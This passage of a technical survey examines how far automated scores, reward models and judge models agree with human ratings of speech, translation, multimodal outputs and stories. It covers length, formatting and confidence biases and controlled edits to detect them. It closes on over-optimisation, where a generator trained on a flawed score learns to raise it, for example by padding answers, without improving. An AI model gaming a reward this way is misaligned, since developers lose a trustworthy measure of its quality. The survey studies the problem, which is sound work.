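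Choosing the best of several outputs for one prompt depends on output-level agreement instead. Suppose a developer used the invented scores to pick one of the three recordings of each sentence. Program P's choices would have an average human score of 6.2, barely above the 6.1 expected from picking at random. Program Q's choices would average 7.6, the highest possible, even though Q ranks the generators wrongly. The score only has to compare outputs for the same prompt, so it doesn't matter if it is too high for every answer to an easy question. Most learned translation metrics score each output separately, but *PEAR* (2026) trains a metric to score one translation relative to another, which is closer to this task.

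Filtering is more demanding because a program must accept or reject each output on its own, often with no alternative to compare it with. A metric that scores short sentences too high could still identify the best recording of each sentence, but a filter with one fixed threshold would let through too many bad recordings of short sentences. Scores therefore have to be comparable across prompts, at least near the threshold.

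In 2026 WMT added a task in which programs label each translation as error-free or not. WMT scores the programs with the Matthews correlation, which is Pearson's correlation applied to two sets of yes-or-no answers. Accuracy could be misleading. If 90% of translations had errors, a program that labelled every translation as having errors would be 90% accurate without identifying any of the error-free ones.

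If a developer kept only the recordings that program P scored at 7 or more, 2 of the 6 recordings kept would have a human score that high, and the Matthews correlation would be -0.22. Program Q would make no mistakes at that threshold. Choosing a threshold also requires data. WMT asked teams that submitted quality scores to choose their own threshold for the new task, and a team can only do this sensibly if it has human ratings of similar translations.

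## Whether agreement carries over to new domains, media and generators

Developers mostly need automated scores for outputs that nobody has rated yet. Those outputs may come from a better generator than the ones used to test the score, cover an unfamiliar subject or combine media in a new way. In these cases, a score's agreement with human ratings on older outputs is only a rough guide to its agreement on the new ones.

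### Better speech generators

*REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested speech judges on two sets of paired Chinese speech clips. The Standard set has 400 pairs from the *SpeechJudge* test data, which come from the same six generators as its training data. The Fine set uses four strong, recent generators and texts from six settings, including smart speakers, customer service and novels. Ten annotators picked the better clip in each pair, considering pronunciation, naturalness, human-likeness and expressiveness together. Song and colleagues kept only the 207 pairs in which at least seven annotators chose the same clip.

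They also trained their own judge, REAL-Judge, using human choices from the *SpeechJudge* data. For each training pair, two audio models described the differences between the clips, and a timing program located every character in the recording. A text model compared the two descriptions and had the audio models recheck the clips wherever the descriptions conflicted. It then wrote a report linking each remark, such as a pause in the wrong place, to a moment in the clip. REAL-Judge learned to write such reports from the 11,947 whose verdict matched the human choice. The table shows how often each judge picked the clip that people preferred.

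| Judge | Type | Standard | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni | General model | 79.8% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | General model | 80.4% | 58.3% |
| MiMo-Audio | General model, the starting point for REAL-Judge | 68.4% | 54.0% |
| REAL-Judge | Trained on speech preferences | 84.4% | 65.4% |
| UniSRM | Trained on speech preferences | 80.8% | 63.3% |
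| SpeechJudge | Trained on speech preferences | 83.0% | 58.5% |

With 207 pairs, the margin of error on the Fine set is 6 to 7 points, so the top four judges are too close to rank. SpeechJudge's 24.5-point drop is far too large to be chance. Gemini and Qwen3.5-Omni lost only about 12 points. SpeechJudge and REAL-Judge were trained on speech from the generators in the Standard set, which probably gave them an advantage there but not on the Fine set. But Qwen3-Omni lost 22 points without that training, so training can't fully explain the drops.

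The Fine set differs from the Standard set in more than difficulty. The *SpeechJudge* raters said which clip was more natural, while the Fine annotators gave an overall preference. The texts and the rules for keeping a pair also differ. So do the faults in the clips, since a speech recogniser got 6.6% of the characters wrong in the Standard set but only 1.3% in the Fine set. A judge can therefore do well on the Standard set by noticing garbled words, whereas the Fine set depends more on whether the pauses fit the sense and the tone suits the text. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell how much of SpeechJudge's fall came from the better generators.

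Some of the low accuracy may also come from the labels. If listeners in general were evenly split on a pair, ten of them would still vote 7 to 3 or more decisively about a third of the time (352 of the 1,024 possible outcomes). The Fine set may therefore include pairs that no judge could predict.

Other tests of audio judges have used only pairs that are easy to tell apart. *AudioJudge* (2025) used pairs whose mean opinion scores differed by more than 1 point on the five-point scale, and *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) used 60 pairs with an average gap of about 1.7. A judge that does well on such pairs may still be of little use to a developer choosing between two strong generators.

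### The right order with the wrong gaps

Song and colleagues also used REAL-Judge's verdicts on the Fine pairs to calculate how often each of the four generators won. The resulting ranking matched the human one, and the two sets of win rates had a correlation of 0.96. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because four generators can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time.

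The judge's win rates were almost the same as people's for the two generators in the middle, CosyVoice3 (57.4% from the judge, 56.7% from people) and VoxCPM2 (51.1% and 51.0%). But they were 14.6 points too low for the best generator, Qwen3-TTS, and 13.4 points too high for the worst, OmniVoice.

Random mistakes would produce this kind of error. Suppose a generator wins a share $p$ of its comparisons according to people, and the judge is right on each pair with probability $q$. The win rate from the judge's verdicts will be about

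$$\hat{p} = qp + (1-q)(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $q = 0.65$, the measured win rate is only 0.3 times as far from 50% as the true one, so a generator that people prefer 70% of the time appears to win only 56%. The ranking stays the same as long as $q$ is above one half and there are enough pairs. But CosyVoice3's win rate hardly changed, so the judge can't have made mistakes equally often for every generator, which makes the gaps harder to correct.

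### Other kinds of speech and other languages

*TTSDS2* (2025) compared automated scores with new listening tests of 20 speech generators on clean recordings, noisy recordings, everyday speech and children's speech. Its own score, which compares features of generated speech with those of real speech, had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with listeners across the four. Among networks that predict listeners' ratings, only SQUIM did well, averaging 0.57. Every other score averaged below 0.3, except for some measures of how closely a voice matches the target speaker.

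Part of the reason may be that predictors of this kind learned to detect the faults of older audio, such as crackling. Bamgbose and colleagues found that six of eight such models reacted to changes in speed, but none reliably detected wrong sounds, wrong syllable stress or misplaced phrase breaks, all of which can still occur in audio that doesn't crackle.

Agreement also varies by language. *Layer-wise Analysis for Quality of Multilingual Synthesized Speech* (2025) tested existing predictors on several languages. Some ranked speech systems well in languages outside their training data, but none was consistent across all of them. A simpler method, measuring the distance between features of natural and synthetic speech, had a higher worst-case correlation (above 0.5 on collections with only neural generators). The worst case matters to a developer with no ratings in the new language, who can't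 check whether a predictor works there. Translation metrics had similar trouble when WMT added more diverse languages in 2025.

### New subjects in translation

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) found that metrics trained on human ratings agreed less with people on biomedical texts, while metrics without that training did not. Such comparisons are hard to interpret if more than the subject changes. For example, if the biomedical annotators are less consistent than the news annotators, a metric will seem to get worse on biomedical texts even if it works equally well on both kinds of text.

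Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, designed a dataset to avoid this problem. For each of three language pairs, the same annotators marked errors in the same six systems' translations of news, which metric developers commonly use, and of texts on two technical subjects new to the metrics. They made 18,800 annotations in all.

At first the metrics seemed to cope well with the new subjects, with agreement of up to 0.69 on single segments. Much of this success disappeared once Schmidt and colleagues took disagreement between annotators into account. On chemistry texts, the metrics' agreement with people was 0.78 to 0.83, while people's agreement with one another was 0.96. (These figures come from a different calculation than the 0.69, so they don't mean that the metrics did better on chemistry.)

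Raw agreement depends on both the metric and the ratings, so it can hide a real decline in the metric's performance. As in the calculation for GSRM, noise in the ratings multiplies a metric's correlation by about $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the reliability of the ratings. The numbers below are invented.

| Subject | Reliability of ratings | Metric's correlation with noise-free ratings | Observed correlation |
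|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Chemistry | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The metric is much worse at scoring chemistry text than news, but this is hard to see because the human ratings for chemistry are less noisy. This could happen if most errors in chemistry were clear-cut, such as the wrong name for a compound, while many in news were matters of style.

Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing how well a metric agrees with people to how well people agree with one another on the same subject. Both figures should use the same number of annotations, because averaging several annotations raised agreement between people by up to 0.11.

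Agreement on scores also may not extend to where the errors are, so testing a judge on scores alone doesn't show whether its error marks are equally good. Almaghout and colleagues compared the words marked as errors in translations. The overlap (F1) was 0.45 between two rounds of human annotation and 0.30 between people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini's scores sometimes agreed with people's better than a second human round did.

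### Nine tasks with a stated criterion

A general judge should also be able to switch media and criteria without retraining. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Omni-Reward* on 3,725 pairs from nine tasks. Six tasks involve generating text, images, video, sound, 3D objects or edited images, and the other three involve written answers about images, videos or recordings. Each pair comes with a criterion, such as facial symmetry for two portraits of an owl-like character, so the prettier picture may not be the correct choice.

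Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and then chose the better output or declared a tie. Jin and colleagues removed 23% of the examples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, which is high compared with most ratings of speech or translation. A narrow criterion probably makes agreement easier, because annotators don't have to weigh symmetry against colour or detail.

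The table shows accuracy on the six generation tasks, excluding ties, so guessing would score 50%. A dash means the model can't take sound as input.

| Model | Text | Images | Video | Sound | 3D objects | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 88.3% | 70.8% | 72.5% | – | 77.7% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o (general) | 86.9% | 69.6% | 73.2% | 53.3% | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| PickScore (trained on image choices) | 49.2% | 69.6% | 76.0% | – | 67.1% | 57.5% |
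| HPSv2 (trained on image choices) | 49.2% | 73.7% | 73.6% | – | 70.5% | 60.9% |
| UnifiedReward (trained on images and video) | 68.6% | 68.9% | 79.8% | – | 68.6% | 46.9% |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT (trained by Jin and colleagues) | 85.8% | 67.1% | 72.8% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 65.7% |

The general models are from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. Each task has only 229 to 529 pairs, so gaps of a few points could be chance, but the larger differences are informative. PickScore and HPSv2 are no better than guessing on text, as expected of image models, but PickScore does at least as well on video as the two general models. A score for still images can evidently carry over to video, at least under these criteria. GPT-4o, one of the best models on text, is close to guessing on sound.

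An overall average can hide such a weakness. Jin and colleagues average only the tasks a model can do, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 76.7% excludes the two audio tasks, while GPT-4o's 73.1% includes them. On the seven tasks both models can do, GPT-4o averages 76.3%, almost the same as Claude. With ties included, Jin and colleagues name Claude the strongest commercial model at 66.5%, but GPT-4o averages 67.8% on the same seven tasks.

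Allowing ties made the test harder for every model. It also favoured models that output a numerical score, because Jin and colleagues applied tie calibration to these models on the test itself, while judge models had to declare ties without it.

Accuracy also varies within one medium. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of pictures and mixed picture-and-text outputs, with 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks. Judges were right on 54 to 83% of pairs when the edit involved text in the picture, but on 49 to 72% for one set of general edits. A single accuracy figure for image editing would depend on how many of each kind of edit the test contained.

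### Training across media and criteria

Jin and colleagues trained a scorer from MiniCPM-o-2.6, a small general model, on 317,000 preference pairs. None of the pairs involved generated sound or 3D objects. They also trained versions on only part of the data.

| Training data | Text | Images | Video | Sound | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 58.5% | 61.2% | 54.8% | 54.9% |
| Text | 85.3% | 51.5% | 49.8% | 58.1% | 56.1% |
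| Generated images and video | 59.8% | 67.8% | 73.6% | 58.8% | 77.3% |
| Everything | 85.8% | 67.1% | 72.8% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Training the model on only text or only pictures made it worse at judging the other. Training on everything kept nearly all the gains in both. The model also improved on 3D objects, but it receives each one as a set of pictures taken from different angles. Sound is therefore a better example of transfer to a new medium, and the gain there was smaller.

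The scorer also needed training to follow a criterion. About 69,000 of the pairs included a criterion that GPT-4o wrote to fit one of the two outputs. Without these pairs, accuracy on text dropped from 85.8% to 62.3%, lower than before any training. Training a scorer on one general preference may therefore make it less able to apply a different one on request.

Even strong judge models tend to fall back on their own preferences. Jin and colleagues had models choose from each pair, first without a criterion and then with one. When a model's first choice was wrong under the criterion, its accuracy on the second choice was lower than when the first choice was right, by 26.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 18.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that a judge told to score only naturalness may still reward the qualities it generally prefers. But some of the pairs where the first choice was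 wrong may just be hard. A model that can't detect a lopsided face will get the pair wrong both times, even if it follows instructions well.

Reward models for text have similar difficulties. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on prompts that expressed different users' preferences, each with more than two responses to choose from. The best model picked the right response only 49.3% of the time, though guessing would have scored below 50%.

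### Video with its own sound

Some faults appear only when media are combined. A viewer would find a realistic video of rain absurd if it were paired with a clean recording of waves. Developers often try to cover such cases by combining several scores. *OmniNFT* (2026), for example, uses two scores for the video, one for audio quality, one for how well the sound fits the prompt and one for synchronisation.

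Adding a video score $f$ to an audio score $g$ can't detect a mismatch. Suppose one clip has rain with the sound of rain, and another has a beach with the sound of waves. Swapping the soundtracks ruins both, but the total for the two clips stays the same:

$$f(\text{rain}) + g(\text{rain}) + f(\text{beach}) + g(\text{waves}) = f(\text{rain}) + g(\text{waves}) + f(\text{beach}) + g(\text{rain})$$

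If the sum falls for one swapped clip, it rises by the same amount for the other. Only a score that uses the picture and sound together can detect the fault.

In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to do this, starting from Qwen3-Omni. They first trained it to imitate Gemini 3.1 Pro's written comparisons of pairs with obvious differences. In a trial, Gemini agreed with people on 80% of easy pairs but only 60% of hard ones, so for the hard pairs annotators chose the better clip and named their reasons, such as audio quality or match to the prompt. The team then trained the judge to imitate only the Gemini comparisons of hard pairs that matched both the annotators' choice and their reasons.

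The final stage of VA-Judger's training was reinforcement learning. Half the reward depended on choosing the right clip, and the other half was the share of the annotators' reasons on which VA-Judger scored that clip higher. If the annotators named two reasons and VA-Judger chose the right clip but scored it higher on only one of them, the reward was (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

Huang and colleagues tested it on 400 easy pairs, 250 hard pairs from familiar generators, and 500 pairs from five commercial generators that were not in the training data, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

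| Score | What it uses | Easy | Hard, familiar generators | New generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | Video quality and match to the prompt | 62.3% | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | Audio quality | 58.5% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| ImageBind | Similarity of sound and picture | 61.3% | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| CLAP | Similarity of sound and prompt | 51.3% | 52.0% | 66.2% |
| Average of seven scores, without CLAP | Video, sound and prompt | 67.0% | 58.0% | 52.4% |
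| Qwen3-Omni, with written reasoning | Everything together | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| VA-Judger | Everything together | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% |

VA-Judger lost only 2.6 points on the new generators, well within the margin of error. But each familiar pair was two attempts by the same generator at the same prompt, so the new pairs may have been easier in some ways.

The average of seven scores did little better than guessing on the new generators. Scoring each medium separately doesn't fully explain this, because three of the seven scores compare sound with picture. Huang and colleagues suggest that scores based on overall similarity or timing can miss local defects and mismatches in meaning.

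They conclude that VA-Judger beats the automatic metrics on both familiar and new generators, but their appendix shows that CLAP, which doesn't use the picture, was right on 66.2% of the new pairs, slightly more often than VA-Judger. The viewers' choices there may have depended heavily on whether the sound followed the prompt. CLAP was close to chance on the other two sets, so a developer who had tested it only on those would have discarded it. Audiobox's production-quality score fell from 64.3% on the easy pairs to 36.2% on the new ones, where choosing the opposite of what it favoured would have been right about as often as VA-Judger.

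### One general score or several specialised ones

The case for a general judge is strongest when a fault involves more than one medium or the criterion changes often. General models also led on the Fine speech pairs, where a judge trained on older speech lost most of its advantage. They are easy to upgrade because a developer can run the same instructions on a newer model. But a general judge's performance can vary widely between media. GPT-4o was excellent at judging text but nearly useless at judging sound.

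Specialised scoring models are usually smaller and cheaper to run, and some are better in their own medium. UnifiedReward reaches 79.8% on video against 73.2% for GPT-4o, a large enough lead to matter to a developer who only makes silent video. Combining several of these models works poorly if nobody knows which of their scores still match human judgement. The developer would have to set the weights using new human choices, and could also use those choices to train a joint judge.

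In either case, the developer needs some human judgements of the new outputs before relying on the score. A small sample can only rule out bad choices. The 207 Fine pairs, for example, were enough to show that SpeechJudge's agreement with people had fallen, but not to choose between Gemini and REAL-Judge. If several people judge each pair, the same sample also shows how often people agree with each other, which can be compared with the score's agreement.

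## Whether scores track naturalness or other qualities

An automated score may agree with human judgement for the wrong reason. If the answers people like best are usually also the longest, a program that only counts words will often pick the same ones. Formatting, a confident tone and familiar phrasing can also act as cues. A score that relies on such cues fails when they don't match quality, for example when a clumsy answer is long.

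### Separating a cue from quality

The most direct method is a controlled edit, in which researchers change one cue, leave everything else alone and check whether the score moves. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to rewrite a wrong answer so that it sounds like an expert who is certain, without changing the claim or adding sources. In another edit, the model formats a faulty mathematical solution like a textbook page and leaves the errors in. If a judge scores the edited answer higher, it is responding to tone or layout.

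Researchers who have only existing outputs can use regression, which estimates how much a score rises with the cue among outputs of equal quality. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Words | Quality according to experts | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 200 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 200 | 5 | 9 |

The two long answers score 3 points more on average than the two short ones, but they are also better by 1 point. B and C are equally good, and C still scores 2 points more. A regression on all four answers finds an exact fit:

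$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.02 \times \text{words}$$

Quality therefore explains 1 point of the gap and length explains 2. A controlled edit that added 100 words of harmless filler to A would show the same thing, because A's score would rise from 5 to 7, above B's, even though B is better.

Both methods have weaknesses. Padding an answer with filler makes it more tedious, so a lower score may be correct. Regression depends on the quality ratings, and if the experts also overrate long answers, the regression will attribute some of the effect of length to quality.

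Comparisons that don't account for text length at all can be badly misleading. In He, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, people seemed to prefer chatbot answers that scored higher on surprisal, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict. But the score adds up the surprisal of every word, so a longer text scores higher even if each of its words is just as predictable. People may only have preferred longer answers.

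### Confident and familiar text

Raters follow such cues too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers then marked errors in the answers and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

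| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers put the three styles in exactly the wrong order. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the true error rates for cautious and authoritative answers could be closer than the measured 12.5% and 24.6%. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance. Cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

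A separate group's overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores.

Raters also let one quality affect their view of another. Hosking and colleagues showed raters answers to a different question from the one asked. The raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although the facts were no worse. Similarly, a listener who hears a voice give the wrong closing time might rate the voice as less natural.

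In a regression of overall scores on ten kinds of error, refusals lowered the scores most and factual errors much less. Fluency errors had no measurable effect, but only about 1% of the answers had any, so the regression can't show whether raters care about fluency.

Familiar wording is a subtler cue. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters' preferences contain a liking for typical text, and write the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

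$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's true usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a language model assigns to it before preference training, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above 0, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful responses.

To estimate $\alpha$, the team took 6,874 pairs of responses from a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The team used the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) to avoid adding up surprise over a whole text. They got an $\alpha$ of 0.57 ± 0.07 with one language model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a weight of 0.57 would mean that a one-unit lead in typicality raises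 the chance of being preferred from 50% to about 64%.

Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. The more typical response may also have been clearer or better organised, and the regression would count a preference for those qualities as a preference for typical text. *Verbalized Sampling* treats the preference for typical text as a bias, which makes sense for jokes and stories, where predictability is a weakness, but less clearly for naturalness. Howcroft and colleagues defined naturalness as how likely a native speaker would be to use the output in the situation. That is close to what $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ estimates, so a rater who prefers the more typical of two sentences may be judging naturalness well.

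### Length and style in reward and judge models

Reward models are trained on people's choices, so they can pick up the same cues and exaggerate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for this by editing one feature of a response at a time and measuring how strongly the feature correlates with people's choices and with the model's. If the correlation is weak for people but strong for the model, the model has amplified a small pattern in its training data.

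Judge models differ in the direction of their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them on two kinds of answer pairs. When the longer answer contained filler, three judges, one of them a Llama model, tended to prefer it, while a Claude model leaned slightly towards the shorter answer and GPT-4o was almost neutral. When the shorter answer had been cut off, making the longer one more complete, every judge picked the longer one at least 88% of the time. Without the second test, Claude's result could have looked like a general preference for shorter answers.

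Newer judges no longer favor padded text as older ones did, but some now seem to mark it down. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares five judge models from 2026 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which it groups as judges of 2024. It counts how many verdicts in 100 change after an edit, beyond those that change by chance, and calls a judge biased only if the excess is clearly above 5. The threshold is needed because, for a consistent judge, even a few changed verdicts would be statistically significant.

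In the ordinary padding test, the excess was 16 for one of the older judges and at most 3 for any of the 2026 judges. When the padding was added to the better answer, the excess was 4 and 7 for the older judges but 10 to 19 for the new ones. The most likely explanation is that the new judges penalise padding so heavily that they reject an answer they would otherwise have chosen. Across all twelve bias tests, the typical 2026 judge had an average excess of 9.7, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so there has been little overall progress since GPT-4o.

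Reward models show a similar reversal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on mathematics questions, because a correct solution can be very short or very long. An older reward model scored wordy correct solutions higher than short ones, while some of the best current models scored them lower. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) attributes the change to developers overcorrecting for length bias in their training data. This made the models less likely to score a long correct solution above a short wrong one.

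Removing one cue can also increase a model's reliance on another. If the preferred answers in the training data are both longer and more heavily formatted, the model can still learn to favour formatting after their length is balanced. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) therefore corrects for several cues when the reward model is in use, without retraining it. The cues are counts of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that make text bold. The method cannot correct for cues that developers have not chosen to count.

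Corrections for judge models have had mixed results. *Judging the Judges* tested 20 combinations of model and correction strategy on chatbot answers. Five significantly improved accuracy when each was considered alone, but only two remained significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, with gains of 11.5 and 7.5 points.

### Accuracy against fluency in translation

Human scores for translations usually add accuracy and fluency errors together, so a metric can agree well with people while measuring only one kind of error. Suppose raters give three translation systems these average penalties.

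| System | Accuracy penalty | Fluency penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A metric that detected every accuracy error and nothing else would have a correlation of 0.87 with the total, while one that did the same for fluency errors would have a correlation of 0. This gap exists only because these systems differ more in accuracy than in fluency. Accuracy's share of the two variances, the balance $\beta$, is 0.80.

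Shayegh and Kazemi change the balance by weighting the systems unequally. If B's weight drops from a third to a tenth and A and C share the rest equally, $\beta$ falls to 0.59, the accuracy detector's correlation falls to 0.69 and the fluency detector's rises to 0.48. However, the three systems then provide only as much information as 2.4 equally weighted ones. To limit this loss, the method searches for the most even weights that give the chosen balance.

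Shayegh and Kazemi applied the method to several versions of the metrics MetricX and xCOMET. On Chinese-to-English data from 2023, the metrics' ranking changed repeatedly as the balance shifted, while on English-to-German data from 2024 it hardly changed. They picked these two datasets to illustrate the two possibilities, so the results don't show how common each one is. Reweighting also can't help much if the systems differ mainly in accuracy. Even at a fixed balance, the choice of systems affected which metric ranked first.

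The penalties also favour accuracy. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional translators used a procedure called RATE to judge English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT evaluation. They rated each error's severity from 1 to 5, then scored accuracy and fluency separately from 1 to 100. They took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation, and marked about seven times as many errors.

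Errors of form, such as grammar and style, were nearly twice as common as errors of meaning (3.0 per segment against 1.6) but milder, with an average severity of 2.7 against 3.9. Form errors made up a little more than half of the total severity. Popov and colleagues also converted their marks to MQM penalties, with 5 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Major errors, most of which concern meaning, were 40% of the errors but 77% of the penalty. Unnatural phrasing therefore affects an MQM score much less than its frequency would suggest.

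Separate scores changed how machines compared with people. The table shows the human translation and four of the seven machine systems.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 |

Two machine systems beat the human translation on accuracy, but none beat it on fluency. With equal weights, the human translation and Dubformer are almost tied, at 83.9 each. The human translation comes first if the chosen weight for fluency is above about 49%, and Dubformer comes first if it is below.

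The results cover one language pair and one set of human translations. The machine systems are from 2024, so newer ones may match the human translations in fluency. Raters may also have counted some of the translator's freer choices as inaccuracies. Even so, a metric that matched the combined score would not show that the human translation was the most natural.

### Stories

Taste probably matters more for stories than for any other kind of text discussed here. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models and judge models could pick the preferred story out of four for each of 1,133 prompts. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o did best among existing models and was right 66.3% of the time. It reached 73.3% on prompts where fluency most clearly set the preferred story apart, but only 63.7% where creativity did. Several reward models did worse than guessing,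 and one was right only 14.9% of the time.

Many of the existing models did much worse when the preferred story was by a person and the other three were by language models. Xia and colleagues conclude that these models favour machine-written stories. One judging method was right 94% of the time on prompts with only machine-written stories and 54% of the time on those with a human story. The way the team built the test may have widened the gap. For 394 machine-only prompts, four judge models voted on the ranking and people then checked it, keeping the models' order when they couldn't decide, so the 94% may partly reflect judge models agreeing with other judge models. For another 509 prompts, the team assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm this.

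Xia and colleagues also trained their own model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs, and its best version reached 75.0% accuracy. In an early attempt, they used human stories as the preferred examples and machine stories as the rejected ones, and accuracy stayed below 30%. They suspect the model learned surface differences between human and machine writing instead of story quality. For the final data, they had language models write versions closer in style, for example by changing only the ending of a human story. Some of the problem may remain, because StoryReward tends to choose stories with an unusual number of very short or very long sentences, which is typical of human writing.

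Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, used stories posted on Reddit and measured preference by upvotes. At first, the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs, so a program could have matched readers' preferences that often just by counting words. They removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained on the unbalanced data levelled off at about 70% accuracy on the balanced test and still picked the longer story in most cases.

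On the 2,480 balanced test pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate existing judge, at 73%, and the best models trained on *LitBench* data reached 78%. Training a judge to write out its reasons before deciding lowered its accuracy to 72%, whereas reasoning seemed to help in the speech tests.

The 78% seems to reflect what Reddit readers like more than a general sense of good writing. Fein and colleagues had a trained model pick the best and worst of a large set of new machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts. People chose the model's favourite only 56.4% of the time, although such extremes should be easy to tell apart. On five other tests of writing, mostly of edited or machine-written text, the model scored 47%, 48%, 50%, 54% and 67%.

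Naturalness had little influence on the readers' choices. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that popular stories often had a twist or surprising humour, while unpopular ones were often dry or confusing. Some of the losing stories had grammatical errors, but these were not generally why they lost. A model could therefore predict these votes well without being able to identify awkward sentences.

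### When a cue is part of what people like

Defenders of preference-trained scores can argue that some of these cues are good reasons to prefer an output rather than biases. A longer answer may explain more, headings make a long answer easier to scan, and many readers enjoy a lively tone. A score meant to predict which output people will choose, for whatever reason, should take these cues into account. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that the effect of answer style is hard to separate from genuine preference when users can ask anything they like.

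This reply works better for some cues than for others. Readers who like short paragraphs will still like them after learning that they influenced the choice, but readers who trusted a confident falsehood would presumably want to change their verdict after learning the facts. *compar:IA* also warns that users may judge a faster answer to be more fluent, although speed is not a property of the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers can detect and reduce verbosity and formatting habits more easily than flattery, which raters may reward without noticing.

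The reply also works only for scores of overall preference. Adding three natural sentences to a spoken answer doesn't make the voice more natural, so a naturalness score should hardly change, even if listeners like the longer answer better. Developers can check which quality a score tracks by asking people separate questions about naturalness and overall preference for the same edited pairs, then comparing each set of answers with the score.

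## Whether agreement lasts when a generator is trained on the score

A score that partly rewards length can be useful for comparing finished generators, as long as their outputs are about equally long. But if developers train a generator to raise that score, it can learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. The score then agrees with human judgement less than before, even though the scoring method hasn't changed. This is called over-optimisation, in which an automated score keeps rising while human-judged quality stalls or falls.

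### How selection and training find a score's errors

Developers use scores to improve outputs in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the generator produces $n$ outputs for a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, and training changes the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Both methods favour outputs whose scores are too high. Suppose that the quality of a generator's outputs has a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the score is quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs will score about 2.5 points above average. Half of that is error, so a person would find the output only about 1.25 points better than average.

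Rare, large scoring errors are more dangerous. If one output in 1,000 has a fault that wrongly raises its score above all others, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 outputs will select a faulty one for 1.6% of prompts, and choosing from 1,000 will do so for 63%.

Reinforcement learning can make such a fault common, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the usual training goal as

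$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

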